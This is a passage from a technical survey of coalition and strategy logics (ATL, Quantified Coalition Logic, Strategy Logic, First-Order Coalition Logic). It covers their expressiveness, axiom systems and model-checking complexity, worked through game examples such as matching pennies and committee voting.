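The translation of long-run rational capability into ATL assumes that preferences do not change during play. It replaces "C has a rational strategy to keep φ true" with "C can keep φ true and keep its members rational at every step". This would be correct if undominated strategies always remained undominated, but the two cars are a counterexample. At the start, waiting forever is undominated for car 1, because any strategy that would ever move first risks a crash, and any other strategy does no better if car 2 never moves. Once car 2 has crossed, waiting forever is dominated, although car 1's preferences have not changed. So at the start car 1 has a rational strategy for never crossing but no move that is sure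 to preserve this capability, a situation that the translation makes impossible.

### Outsiders with goals of their own

Another approach is to assume that outsiders pursue particular goals. In an example from *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents*, Alice is coming to campus to see her supervisor, and Bob wants to meet Alice there. Bob need not prepare for everything that Alice could do, but only for the actions that secure Alice's goal. Goranko distinguishes three kinds of conditional ability:

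- Bob has a proactive ability if one action of his works with every action that secures Alice's goal. For example, if all the possible meeting places are in one building, Bob can wait at its only entrance.
- Bob has a reactive ability if, for each action that secures Alice's goal, he has an action that works with it. This is enough if Bob finds out where Alice is going before he has to act.
- Alice and Bob have a cooperative ability if Alice has an action that secures her own goal and also enables Bob to secure his.

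Proactive and reactive ability are α-effectivity and β-effectivity with Alice's options limited to those that secure her goal.

Agents cannot always rely on their conditional abilities at the same time. Suppose car 2's goal is to avoid a crash at the next step. Only waiting guarantees this, so car 1 has the proactive ability to get across by moving. Car 2 has the same ability if car 1 has the same goal. But if both cars rely on this ability, both move and they crash.

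The definitions also give odd results when the outsider cannot secure its goal. In matching pennies, no action of agent 2 guarantees a mismatch. So if agent 2's goal is a mismatch, agent 1 trivially has the proactive ability to bring about anything, including a match.

In socially friendly coalition logic, the formula ⟨C⟩(φ; ψ₁, …, ψₖ) means that coalition C has a joint action that guarantees φ and also leaves the other agents able to bring about any one of ψ₁, …, ψₖ. For example, Ann, Bill and Charlie are discussing how to spend the family's savings. Ann can pay for an expensive kitchen and still leave the others enough for a car or a holiday, but not for a mid-priced car and a holiday. As of 2023, it was an open question whether the proposed axioms for this logic are complete, because the published proof contained an error.

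Enqvist and Goranko go further and give every coalition a goal at once. A coalitional goal assignment γ assigns a temporal condition γ(C) to each coalition C, which may be trivial. The formula [γ] has the following truth clause:

[γ] is true at q if and only if there is a joint strategy s for all agents such that, for every coalition C, γ(C) is true on every path in out(q, s_C), where s_C is C's part of s.

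All the agents follow one joint strategy, and each coalition's part of that strategy guarantees the coalition's goal even if all the other agents deviate. The ATL formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is the special case where only C has a non-trivial goal.

If only individual agents have goals, Enqvist and Goranko call such a joint strategy a co-equilibrium. They consider it more suitable than Nash equilibrium for games in which agents either achieve their goals or fail. However, a co-equilibrium exists only if each agent could secure its goal alone. Independence then allows the agents to follow their separate strategies together, so a conjunction of ATL formulas can also express that a co-equilibrium exists.

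The operator adds more when coalitions overlap. Suppose Alice and Bob want to exchange server passwords but do not trust each other. Their joint goal is for both to get access. Alice's own goal is that Bob gets access only if she does, and Bob's own goal is the reverse. Sending each other a password at the same time is a joint strategy for the exchange, but it does not protect either of them if the other sends a false one.

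Goranko adds a second round in which Alice and Bob each check the password they received and, if that password was false, can change their own. One joint strategy can then achieve all three goals. This depends on the rules preventing anyone from changing their password after receiving a correct one, since otherwise Bob could keep Alice's password and change his own.

To protect several coalitions at once, an agent may need to remember who deviated. In an example from Enqvist and Goranko, agents 1 and 2 have to keep p true whatever agent 3 does, and agents 1 and 3 have to keep q true whatever agent 2 does. A deviation by either agent 2 or agent 3 leads to the same state, where agent 1 must choose between p and q. Agent 1 has to preserve p if agent 3 deviated and q if agent 2 did. The sequence of states is the same in both cases, so strategies in this logic have to depend on past actions as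 well as past states.

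## Quantifying over coalitions

Enqvist and Goranko's goal assignments can give every coalition a goal, but only by naming each coalition separately, as formulas of Coalition Logic and ATL also do. This is awkward when a rule depends on something other than names. In a committee of ten that decides by majority, every group of six or more members can pass a motion. There are 386 such groups, so in Coalition Logic "every majority can pass the motion" becomes a conjunction of 386 ability claims. With twenty members, it becomes a conjunction of 431,910. "Some group of three can pass it" and "no group without agent i can pass it" lead to similar lists.

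In *Quantified Coalition Logic*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge replace the names with descriptions. Their logic, QCL, uses coalition predicates, which are true or false of a coalition. In the table, n is the total number of agents.

| Predicate | A coalition satisfies it if it |
|---|---|
| subseteq(C) | has no members outside C |
| supseteq(C) | contains every member of C |
| geq(k) | has at least k members |
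| eq(C) | is C itself |
| subset(C) | has no members outside C and lacks at least one member of C |
| incl(i), excl(i) | contains agent i, does not contain agent i |
| ceq(k) | has exactly k members |
| maj(n) | has more than n/2 members |
| any | is a coalition at all |

The first three are basic, and we can combine them with "not", "and" and "or". The others are abbreviations. We could also define geq(k) as "contains C₁, or contains C₂, …", with a clause for every coalition of at least k members, but this would bring back the long lists.

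QCL has two operators for each predicate P:

- ⟨P⟩φ is true at a state if ⟨C⟩φ is true there for some coalition C that satisfies P.
- [P]φ is true at a state if ⟨C⟩φ is true there for every coalition C that satisfies P.

"Every majority can pass the motion" is then [maj(n)]pass. We can always translate such formulas back into Coalition Logic by listing the coalitions. With three agents, ⟨ceq(2)⟩φ becomes ⟨1,2⟩φ ∨ ⟨1,3⟩φ ∨ ⟨2,3⟩φ, and [ceq(2)]φ becomes the same three formulas joined by ∧. If no coalition satisfies P, then [P]φ is trivially true, even when φ is the contradiction ⊥. No coalition can secure ⊥, so we can use [P]⊥ to say that no coalition satisfies P.

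Modal logicians usually define "every" by placing negations around "some", as when they define □φ as ¬◇¬φ. This does not work for [P], because the operators contain three quantifiers:

| Formula | Coalitions that satisfy P | Joint actions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨P⟩φ | some | some | φ in all |
| ¬⟨P⟩¬φ | every | every | φ in at least one |
| [P]φ | every | some | φ in all |

In matching pennies, ¬⟨ceq(1)⟩¬match is true, since neither player can guarantee a mismatch. But [ceq(1)]match is false, since neither can guarantee a match. (The paper has "every, some, some" for the middle row, which must be a misprint.)

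### Veto players and minimal coalitions

Agent i is a weak veto player for φ if no coalition without i can secure φ:

¬⟨excl(i)⟩φ.

If nobody can secure φ, then everybody is a weak veto player for it. A strong veto player must therefore also belong to some coalition that can secure φ, which adds the condition ⟨incl(i)⟩φ. A coalition C is minimal for φ if it can secure φ and no smaller group within it can:

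⟨eq(C)⟩φ ∧ ¬⟨subset(C)⟩φ.

In the early European Economic Community, a Commission proposal needed twelve votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, so the three together formed a minimal coalition. The other minimal coalitions consisted of two of these three countries together with Belgium and the Netherlands. No country belonged to every minimal coalition, so none was a veto player. If a proposal had needed fourteen votes, France, Germany and Italy would each have had a veto, because without any one of them the remaining members had only thirteen votes.

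These formulas are short in QCL, but Coalition Logic also has short equivalents for concurrent game structures. A coalition never loses abilities when it gains members, so if any coalition without i can secure φ, then N∖{i}, the coalition of all agents except i, can too. Agent i is therefore a weak veto player exactly when ¬⟨N∖{i}⟩φ is true. Similarly, checking whether a coalition is minimal only requires removing one member at a time.

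In *Logics for Coalitional Games*, Ågotnes, Dunne and colleagues define veto players with one clause for every coalition, which makes 1,024 clauses for ten agents. Checking only the largest coalition without a given player would be shorter, but it could miss something a smaller coalition can do, because they do not assume that larger coalitions can do more. For instance, antitrust law may forbid certain coalitions, so a company's rivals might be able to do something in pairs that they cannot do all together.

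### How much shorter the formulas are

QCL has the same expressive power as Coalition Logic because we can always list the coalitions. Ågotnes and colleagues also use the translation to obtain a complete axiom system. It consists of the axioms of Coalition Logic with ⟨eq(C)⟩ in place of ⟨C⟩, axioms for the predicates, and equivalences that expand ⟨P⟩ and [P] into lists. In this system, if every coalition satisfying P can secure φ, so can every coalition satisfying a stricter predicate. They mistakenly print the converse, which fails because every pair that includes agent 1 may be able to secure φ while some other pair cannot.

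QCL's advantage over Coalition Logic is brevity. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that there is an infinite series of QCL formulas whose shortest equivalents in Coalition Logic are exponentially longer. But their proof is for "general models", where the effectivity function need not satisfy any conditions. Their simplest example of a formula with a long translation is ⟨any⟩q, "some coalition can secure q", which in a game is equivalent to ⟨N⟩q. So is "some majority can secure q", because all the agents together are a majority.

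"Every majority can" is different. In a game we only need to list the smallest majorities, since larger ones can do at least as much. This reduces the 386 majorities of a ten-member committee to 210, and the 431,910 of a twenty-member committee to 167,960. The list cannot be any shorter, as the following argument shows for ten members:

1. Take any group C of six. All ten members vote for or against a motion, and each also writes down 0 or 1. Nothing changes after the vote.
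2. In game A, the motion passes if at least six members vote for it, and the numbers do not matter.
3. Game B has one exception. If the members of C are the only ones to vote for the motion, it passes only if the sum of the ten numbers is even.
4. C can pass the motion in game A. In game B it cannot, because the other four might all vote against the motion and make the sum odd.
5. Every other coalition has the same powers in both games. In particular, the other four cannot defeat the motion in game B either, since C might make the sum even.
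6. So a Coalition Logic formula that does not mention C has the same truth value before the vote in both games. But [maj(10)]pass is true only in game A.

Any Coalition Logic formula equivalent to [maj(10)]pass must therefore mention all 210 groups of six. QCL saves space in games, though less often than the general theorem suggests.

Deciding whether any coalition satisfies a given predicate is NP-complete, because predicates can encode arbitrary formulas of propositional logic, with incl(i) as an atomic proposition. The problem is no harder when predicates can also constrain a coalition's size. A short predicate such as geq(1,000,000) is true only of coalitions with at least a million agents, but an algorithm doesn't have to list them all. It can record which of the agents named in the predicate belong to the coalition and how many others do.

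Model checking takes polynomial time for both QCL and Coalition Logic if the model lists what each coalition can force. Such a list is already exponential in the number of agents, so going through all the coalitions adds little. Ågotnes and colleagues do not consider the polynomial-time result very useful, so they also study models written in Reactive Modules, a compact programming language. Model checking is then PSPACE-complete for both logics. This is plausible because an algorithm can examine the coalitions one at a time and reuse the same memory.

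The comparison changes if the model lists only the result of each combination of actions, as the tables in this report do. Model checking then takes polynomial time for Coalition Logic but is NP-hard for QCL. If there are many agents with only one action each, the table has a single entry per state. But ⟨P⟩⊤ is true exactly when some coalition satisfies P, so evaluating it is as hard as the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any coalition satisfies a given predicate.

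### Specifying majority voting

Ågotnes and colleagues use QCL to specify a vote between two outcomes, ω₁ and ω₂:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every majority can select either outcome | [maj(n)]ω₁ ∧ [maj(n)]ω₂ |
| No smaller coalition can select an outcome | ¬⟨¬maj(n)⟩ω₁ ∧ ¬⟨¬maj(n)⟩ω₂ |
| One of the outcomes must result | ⟨any⟩(ω₁ ∨ ω₂) |
| The outcomes cannot both result | ⟨any⟩¬(ω₁ ∧ ω₂) |

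The last two formulas are too weak. For example, ⟨any⟩(ω₁ ∨ ω₂) means only that some coalition can ensure that there is an outcome, which already follows if majorities can select ω₁.

Suppose that three people may each approve of ω₁, of ω₂, of both or of neither, and that an outcome results if at least two people approve of it. Any two voters can bring about either outcome, and nobody can do so alone. Some coalition can ensure that at least one outcome results, and some coalition can ensure that not both do. So all four formulas are true. But both outcomes result if everyone approves of both, and neither results if nobody approves of either.

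Replacing ⟨any⟩ with [any] corrects this. The formula [any](ω₁ ∨ ω₂) means that every coalition can secure ω₁ ∨ ω₂. This includes the empty coalition, which can secure only what is bound to happen, so ω₁ or ω₂ must result. Conversely, if one of them must result, every coalition can secure ω₁ ∨ ω₂. In a game, [any]φ is therefore equivalent to ⟨∅⟩φ, just as ⟨any⟩φ is equivalent to ⟨N⟩φ. The approval vote fails both corrected requirements, as it should.

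With an even number of voters, the corrected specification also rules out ballots that name only an outcome. Suppose four people each vote for ω₁ or ω₂, and three votes are always enough. If voters 1 and 2 choose ω₁ while voters 3 and 4 choose ω₂, the rules must still produce an outcome. Whichever it is, the pair that voted for it can secure it without being a majority. The voters can avoid this if each also writes down 0 or 1 and the sum decides ties, with ω₁ winning if it is even and ω₂ if it is odd. As in matching pennies, neither side can then control the result of a tie.

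The formulas describe powers and do not mention ballots or preferences. Suppose three people vote and the option with fewer votes wins. Any two of them can still select either outcome by both voting against it, so this procedure also satisfies the corrected specification. Ågotnes and colleagues' informal description requires that an outcome wins exactly when a majority states a preference for it. Expressing this would require propositions about how people voted.

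### The same coalition or a new one at each step

QCL looks only one step ahead, and nesting its operators can give misleading results. Suppose that at s₀ agent 1 alone decides whether play stays there or moves to s₁. At s₁, agent 2 alone decides whether play stays or moves to goal, where it remains. Then

⟨ceq(1)⟩⟨ceq(1)⟩goal

is true at s₀, because agent 1 can move play to s₁, where agent 2 can move it to goal. But no single agent can secure goal from s₀. Agent 1 depends on agent 2 at s₁, and agent 2 may never get a turn that matters.

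The inner operator selects its own coalition, and the choice can depend on which state comes next. In Pauly's game, player 1 decides whether player 2 or player 3 will choose among a, b and c, and whoever gets the choice can force a. So ⟨∅⟩⟨ceq(1)⟩a is true at the start, although no player alone can secure a.

To express a long-run ability of one coalition, we have to choose the coalition before its strategy. Let ⟨⟨P⟩⟩Fφ mean that some coalition satisfying P has a joint strategy that eventually makes φ true. We cannot find the states where this is true by putting ⟨P⟩ into the recursion for ATL, as the two-agent example shows:

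| Who must act | States from which they can reach goal |
|---|---|
| agent 1 throughout | goal |
| agent 2 throughout | s₁, goal |
| one agent at each step, possibly a different one | s₀, s₁, goal |

The last row is the least solution of Z ↔ goal ∨ ⟨ceq(1)⟩Z. It includes s₀, where ⟨⟨ceq(1)⟩⟩F goal is false. The correct method is to run the recursion separately for each coalition and then combine the results, which gives s₁ and goal.

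Nesting makes "every coalition can" too hard to satisfy, whereas it makes "some coalition can" too easy. Suppose two employees can each register today, and anyone who has registered can start a machine tomorrow. Each employee has a strategy for starting the machine, which is to register and then start it. But [ceq(1)][ceq(1)]started is false today, because it requires each employee to be able to ensure that both can start the machine tomorrow, and neither can make the other register.

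Changing coalitions are still worth describing. A bill may need a majority at each of several votes, but not the same majority every time. *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives* (2020) places temporary coalitions outside the immediate scope of ATL, whose operators are meant for long-term strategies, and proposes a notation that can also describe how the coalition structure evolves. In *Temporal Qualitative Coalitional Games*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2006) had studied a simpler case, in which the agents face a possibly different game at each point in time. The order of the games is fixed in advance, so one coalition's actions cannot create or remove opportunities for the next, in the way that agent 1's action does for agent 2 at s₀.

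### Variables for coalitions

A more general approach is to add variables for coalitions. In ATL with such variables, we could express that agent i belongs to every coalition that can eventually bring about φ:

∀C(⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ → i ∈ C).

Ågotnes and colleagues decided against adding explicit quantifiers over coalitions. Quantifying over sets from an infinite domain makes it possible to define arithmetic, which makes the logic undecidable, and they expected very high computational complexity even for finite domains. With a fixed, finite set of agents, the quantifier only abbreviates a long conjunction, so the problem there is the amount of computation required.

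Variables can also refer to the same coalition in more than one claim, which QCL's operators cannot do. The formula ⟨ceq(2)⟩p ∧ ⟨ceq(2)⟩q may be true because one pair can secure p and a different pair can secure q. A QCL formula can express that a single pair has both powers only by listing the pairs.

*Higher-Order Coalition Logic*, by Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, uses variables both for agents and for sets of agents. Its basic operator, which we can write as ⟨{x : ψ(x)}⟩φ, means that the coalition of all agents with property ψ can achieve φ, although the paper itself uses square brackets for "can". The property ψ may be any formula of the language, so it can describe roles and relations between agents. For instance, a formula can state that if a group can achieve φ, then so can the group of everyone who collaborates with at least one of its members.

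This language can distinguish the two readings of the nested claim. Suppose that agent 1 is on duty at s₀ and agent 2 at s₁. The formula

⟨{x : duty(x)}⟩⟨{x : duty(x)}⟩goal

is true at s₀, because the description picks out agent 1 first and agent 2 afterwards. A quantified variable X, in contrast, stands for the same set at every state. So "there is a set X with one member such that ⟨X⟩⟨X⟩goal" is false at s₀. The logic has no operators for the long run, however, so it too covers only a fixed number of moves.

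The empty coalition also causes a problem here. Boella and colleagues give a formula for "every coalition whose members are all users can achieve φ". The empty coalition trivially meets this condition because it has no members, so the formula implies that the empty coalition can achieve φ, and hence that φ is bound to happen. A formula about the users' power has to exclude the empty coalition.

When a logic quantifies over individuals, the order of the quantifier and the ability operator matters. If Valerio can make all his supervisors happy at once, then for each supervisor, he can make that supervisor happy. The converse does not hold, because pleasing one supervisor may require an action that annoys another. Boella and colleagues show that their logic validates the first inference and not the second. They use effectivity functions because the standard semantics with an accessibility relation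 would validate both inferences if the same individuals existed at every state.

They also prove their axiom system complete, provided that set variables range only over coalitions that some formula can describe. The full logic is undecidable, but they dispute that this makes quantifying over sets impractical. Quantification over sets of individuals is more tractable than quantification over arbitrary relations, and Rabin proved it decidable on certain infinite trees. This gives some hope for restricted versions but does not answer the objection to the full logic, which has models of other kinds.

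Doherty, Dunin-Kȩplicz and Szałas found such restricted versions in *Tractable Model Checking for Fragments of Higher-Order Coalition Logic*. For a fixed formula, model checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model if we can eliminate the set variables. Suppose we want to know whether some set X meets a condition. If enlarging X can only help, it is enough to test the set of all agents. If X must include every agent its members control, and shrinking X otherwise only helps, we can compute the smallest suitable X by repeatedly adding agents, much as we compute least solutions for ATL.

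Doherty and colleagues also shorten the models. In one example, a concert requires a saxophonist, a bassist and a drummer. With five saxophonists, four bassists and three drummers, 3,255 coalitions can put on a concert. These are the coalitions that contain at least one of each, so a single rule covers them all.

### Groups that know something

The same predicates can describe who knows what. In Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Quantifying Over Coalitions in Epistemic Logic*, ⟨P⟩ᴱφ means that in some group satisfying P, every member knows φ. Similar operators express that the members' pooled knowledge implies φ, or that φ is common knowledge among them. "At least two agents know that at most three agents know φ" is then

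⟨geq(2)⟩ᴱ¬⟨geq(4)⟩ᴱφ.

For four agents, they write this in ordinary epistemic logic by listing all eleven groups with at least two members. The six pairs would be enough, because if everyone in a larger group knows something, so do both members of any pair within it.

A person is a veto knower of a fact if no group can work it out by pooling its knowledge without that person. Suppose a clerk knows that an organisation may call itself an official association if it has paid tax for three years or is registered with the chamber of commerce. The treasurer knows that it has paid the tax, and the secretary knows that it is registered. The clerk and either of the others can work out that the organisation qualifies, but the treasurer and secretary cannot do so without the clerk. Only the clerk is therefore a veto knower by the definition Ågotnes and colleagues give, although they write that everybody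 is. If the rule required both conditions, all three people would be veto knowers.

Minimal coalitions can help to plan communication. Four friends each know one secret, and whenever two of them talk on the phone, they share all the secrets they know. Ågotnes and colleagues choose each call so as to shrink the smallest groups that know all four secrets between them:

| Call | Smallest groups that know all the secrets between them |
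|---|---|
| before any call | {1,2,3,4} |
| 1 and 2 | {1,3,4}, {2,3,4} |
| 3 and 4 | {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4} |
| 1 and 3 | {1}, {3}, {2,4} |
| 2 and 4 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

After four calls, every friend knows everything.

Another example is a committee of four that elects a leader by secret ballot, where a candidate needs three votes to win. The members learn only that Ann won. If one member voted for someone else, the complete ballot is known only to that member, who can infer that the other three all voted for Ann. If the vote was unanimous, nobody knows the complete ballot, because each member considers it possible that one of the others voted differently.

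As with QCL, the predicates add no expressive power to epistemic logic but can make formulas exponentially shorter. However, they raise the complexity of model checking from polynomial time to Δ₂ᴾ-complete. This differs from QCL because an epistemic model has one relation for each agent, so it stays small when there are many agents, while the number of groups to consider grows exponentially.

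## Quantifying over actions and strategies

QCL quantifies over coalitions, but not over what their members do. Each ability claim still has the pattern of Coalition Logic and ATL, in which the coalition has a choice that guarantees the result whatever everyone else chooses. This pattern cannot express that one agent can respond to another's choice before a third chooses, that two agents use the same strategy, or that no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

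### The order of the quantifiers

In matching pennies, let x be the side that agent 1 shows and y the side that agent 2 shows.

| Claim | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃x∀y match | agent 1 has a choice that matches whatever agent 2 shows | no |
| ∀y∃x match | whatever agent 2 shows, agent 1 has a choice that matches it | yes |

These are α-effectivity and β-effectivity again. Coalition Logic expresses the first claim as ⟨1⟩match and, with the help of negation, the second as ¬⟨2⟩¬match.

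Negation is not enough when a third agent chooses last. Suppose that three agents each show a coin. In game A, agent 2 wins if its coin matches agent 1's, and agent 3's coin makes no difference. Game B is the same, except that agent 1 may also pass, and agent 2 then wins if its coin matches agent 3's. Let x, y and z be the choices of agents 1, 2 and 3. The claim

∀x∃y∀z (agent 2 wins)

is true in game A, since agent 2 can copy agent 1. It is false in game B, because if agent 1 passes, agent 2 has to match a coin that it has not seen. But every coalition has the same powers in both games. Agents 1 and 2 together can make agent 2 win or lose, with or without agent 3, and no other coalition can force either result. So no formula of Coalition Logic distinguishes the two games.

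### Strategy Logic

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced a logic with explicit strategies in 2007, for games in which two players take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, study a more general version, Strategy Logic (SL), for any number of agents who move at the same time. It adds the following to the temporal operators:

- ∃xφ means that there is a strategy x for which φ is true, and ∀xφ that φ is true for every strategy x.
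- (a,x)φ means that φ is true when agent a follows strategy x.

Mogavero and colleagues write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and x for the quantifiers. Strategies have perfect recall, and agents have full information. All agents have the same actions at every state, so any agent can follow any strategy.

To evaluate a formula, we record the strategy that each variable stands for and the strategy that each agent is following. The formula ∃xφ is true if φ is true for some choice of strategy for x. The binding (a,x) makes agent a follow the strategy that x stands for, in place of any earlier one. We can evaluate a temporal operator only when every agent has a strategy. The strategies then determine a single path, and Xφ is true if φ is true at the next state on this path, with every strategy continuing from where it was.

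If there are three agents, the ATL formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩Fφ becomes

∃x∃y∀z(1,x)(2,y)(3,z)Fφ.

In general, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ becomes an ∃ quantifier for each member of C, a ∀ quantifier for each agent outside C, a binding for each agent, and then Fφ, with any ability claims inside φ translated the same way. In ATL, agents outside C need not follow a strategy, but this makes no difference because a perfect-recall strategy can produce any sequence of actions along a single path.

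Small changes to this formula express things that ATL cannot. If we write ∃x∀z∃y instead of ∃x∃y∀z, agent 2's strategy can depend on agent 3's, but agent 1's cannot. The formula ∃x∀z(1,x)(2,x)(3,z)Fφ requires agents 1 and 2 to use the same strategy.

SL can also express both readings of the earlier claim that agent a can keep p false forever while always remaining able to make p true. In ∃x(a,x)G(¬p ∧ ∃y(a,y)Xp), the agent may switch to a new strategy y at any time, as in ATL. In ∃x(a,x)G(¬p ∧ Xp), it must keep to x, so the formula is a contradiction.

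### Nash equilibrium

A combination of strategies, one for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose that each agent i has a goal ψᵢ, which it either achieves or fails to achieve. Mogavero and colleagues express the existence of an equilibrium as

∃x₁…∃xₙ(1,x₁)…(n,xₙ) ⋀ᵢ (∃y(i,y)ψᵢ → ψᵢ).

The part after the bindings means that any agent that could achieve its goal by switching to some strategy y already achieves it. In matching pennies the formula is false, because whoever loses could have won by showing the other side of the coin.

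ATL cannot express this, even for a single move. If agent 1 in matching pennies can also cancel the game, its actions are the first three rows of the table. Adding the fourth row also lets agent 1 bet that agent 2 will show heads.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 shows heads | Agent 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| shows heads | 1 wins | 2 wins |
| shows tails | 2 wins | 1 wins |
| cancels | nobody wins | nobody wins |
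| bets on heads | 1 wins | nobody wins |

With three rows there is no equilibrium. If agent 1 cancels, it could have won by matching agent 2's coin. Otherwise, the loser could have won by switching. With the fourth row there is an equilibrium in which agent 1 bets on heads and agent 2 shows heads. Agent 1 wins, and agent 2 would not win by showing tails.

The new row gives no coalition new power. By betting, agent 1 guarantees only that agent 2 does not win, which cancelling already guaranteed. Agent 2 still cannot rule out any of the three results, and together the agents could already bring about any of them. So if play stays at the result forever, every formula of ATL and ATL\* has the same truth value in both games.

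The equilibrium formula can be true even when the agents do badly. In Mogavero and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the police repeatedly question two suspects, who remain free as long as both stay silent. If only one testifies, that one stays free forever and the other goes to jail. If both testify, both go to jail. Each wants to stay free forever. It is an equilibrium for both to stay silent, but it is also an equilibrium for both to testify at once, because neither could then avoid jail by switching to silence.

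Mogavero and colleagues also define a "stability profile", in which no agent can ruin another's success by changing its strategy without affecting its own success. Mutual silence is not a stability profile, since either suspect could testify and remain free while ruining the other's success. Mutual testimony is one, but only because neither suspect succeeds.

### What explicit strategies cost

Model checking a fixed SL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but the time is non-elementary in the size of the formula. Mogavero and colleagues prove that a formula with k switches between "there is" and "for all" can require k-fold exponential memory. An earlier version of their work gave a doubly exponential algorithm for the whole logic, but the algorithm was correct only for what they now call the one-goal fragment, SL[1G].

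In SL[1G], every block of quantifiers comes directly before a binding for each agent and a single temporal condition. The fragment includes ATL\* and also allows shared strategies and quantifiers in any order. Its model checking problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like that of ATL\*.

The lower cost is possible because a strategy that answers another can be worked out one step at a time. To choose the next action, it is enough to know what the other strategies do on the history so far. This fails when a formula compares the results of different strategies. For a single agent, consider

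∀x∃y((1,y)Xp ↔ (1,x)XXq).

Here y's first action must lead to p if and only if x's second action would lead to q, so we cannot choose y's first action without knowing how x continues. The equilibrium formula also compares several outcomes and does not have the one-goal form.

The fragment has a similar advantage in deciding whether a formula is true in some model. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reasoning about Strategies* that this problem is undecidable for SL but solvable in doubly exponential time for SL[1G], as it is for ATL\*.

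### First-Order Coalition Logic

Another way to make quantifiers more manageable is to apply them to single actions. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, do this in a logic they call FOCL. Its formulas consist of atomic propositions, "not", "and", ∀xφ, and ((t₁,…,tₙ))φ, where each tᵢ is a variable or the name of an action. (Hawke's operator for tacit ability looks similar but is unrelated.) The new truth clauses are:

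- ((a₁,…,aₙ))φ is true at q if φ is true at the state that follows q when agents 1, …, n perform a₁, …, aₙ.
- ∀xφ is true at q if φ is true at q for every action that we put in place of x.

The formula ∃xφ is short for ¬∀x¬φ. With two agents, ⟨1⟩φ becomes ∃x∀y((x,y))φ. The claim that separated games A and B becomes ∀x∃y∀z((x,y,z))win, where win means that agent 2 wins. Catta and colleagues use a formula of this form for security games, in which an attacker sees the defender's choice before acting, and the environment may then do anything. They connect it with Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first and a follower gives the best response. The formula expresses the order of the moves but does not require the leader to choose well.

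Catta and colleagues show with two small models that FOCL is more expressive than Coalition Logic. Both have two agents, two actions a and b, and two states: s, where p is true, and t, where it is false. In the first model, play moves to the other state if the agents choose the same action. In the second, it moves if they choose different actions. The formula

∃x((x,x))¬p

means that there is an action that makes p false if both agents perform it. At s, it is true in the first model and false in the second. Coalition Logic cannot tell the models apart, because in both of them neither agent can decide the next state alone and the two together can. In fact, the second model is just the first with the names of agent 2's actions exchanged. Claims about shared actions are therefore informative only if the modeller has given the same name to actions that are alike in some relevant way.

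The table below lists the main axioms of FOCL. In rows that contain ((t)), t stands for a list of actions t₁, …, tₙ.

| Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| (((t))φ ∧ ((t))ψ) ↔ ((t))(φ ∧ ψ) | a combination of actions makes two things true if and only if it makes each of them true |
| ¬((t))φ ↔ ((t))¬φ | a combination of actions leads to exactly one next state |
| ∀xφ → φ[t/x] | what is true for every action is true for any particular action t |
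| ∀x((t))φ → ((t))∀xφ, if x is not in t | the same actions are available at the next state |

The system also has the laws of propositional logic and three rules. One of the rules lets us infer φ → ∀xψ from φ → ψ[t/x] if t does not occur in φ. The rule as printed is too permissive, because it should also require that t not occur in ψ. Otherwise we could start from the tautology "if t makes p true, then t makes p true" and conclude that if some action makes p true, then t does. The completeness proof uses only new names that meet both conditions.

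Catta and colleagues prove that every valid formula is derivable in their axiom system, which they describe as the first complete one for any variant of SL. The proof adds infinitely many new names for actions, so it concerns models that may contain actions the original formulas do not name. For example, with a single agent, the axioms do not prove that ((a))p implies ∀x((x))p, although this implication would hold if a were the only action.

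Model checking for FOCL is PSPACE-complete, compared with polynomial time for Coalition Logic. An algorithm can try the actions for each variable one at a time and reuse the same memory, but there may be exponentially many combinations to try. No algorithm can decide for every FOCL formula whether it is true in some model.

With nested operators, FOCL can distinguish a plan from a strategy. Two formulas about agent 1 at the start of the junction game differ only in whether agent 1's second action x′ comes before or after agent 2's first action y:

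| Formula | Meaning | True at start? |
|---|---|---|
| ∃x∃x′∀y∀y′((x,y))((x′,y′))goal | agent 1 has a plan that reaches goal in two moves | no |
| ∃x∀y∃x′∀y′((x,y))((x′,y′))goal | agent 1 can reach goal in two moves if it sees agent 2's first action | yes |

But each ((…)) covers only one move, so FOCL has the same limit as Coalition Logic. The chain and the loop that we used to prove this limit for Coalition Logic also prove it for FOCL. In both, every combination of actions has the same result, so quantifying over actions does not help.

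### Can Strategy Logic have a complete axiom system?

Mogavero and colleagues claimed in 2017 that deciding whether an SL formula is true in some model is Σ¹₁-hard, which is a stronger claim than undecidability. This would rule out a complete axiom system for SL whose proofs a computer can check. With such a system, a computer could list all the valid formulas by generating one proof after another, and Σ¹₁-hardness would make such a list impossible.

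The argument for Σ¹₁-hardness encoded a tiling problem, in which square tiles have to cover an infinite grid and one particular tile has to recur infinitely often. It used only formulas about the next step, and one can adapt these to FOCL. If the argument were correct, FOCL would have no complete axiom system either, but Catta and colleagues had just found one. When they looked for the mistake, they found a gap in the treatment of the recurring tile, and the original authors confirmed it. The encoding still works for ordinary tiling, where no tile has to recur, so the problem is undecidable. But an undecidable logic can still have a complete axiom system, as ordinary first-order logic does.

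This reopened the question for SL. Catta and colleagues expected that the answer would still be no, but thought a proof would need more than next-step formulas.

Pshenitsyn (2026), in *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic*, proved that SL has no such axiom system and that next-step formulas are enough to show it. The proof translates statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers into SL. In the intended model, the actions are the natural numbers and there are five agents:

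1. At the first move, the choices i, j and k of the first three agents determine the next state. Atomic propositions there record whether j = i + 1, whether k = i + j and whether k = i × j.
2. At the second move, the fourth agent makes a proposition p true by choosing an odd number and false by choosing an even one.
3. A strategy can represent a number, namely its first action.
4. A strategy can also represent a set of numbers. The number i belongs to the set if the strategy chooses an odd number at the second move after the first three agents have chosen i, 0 and 0.
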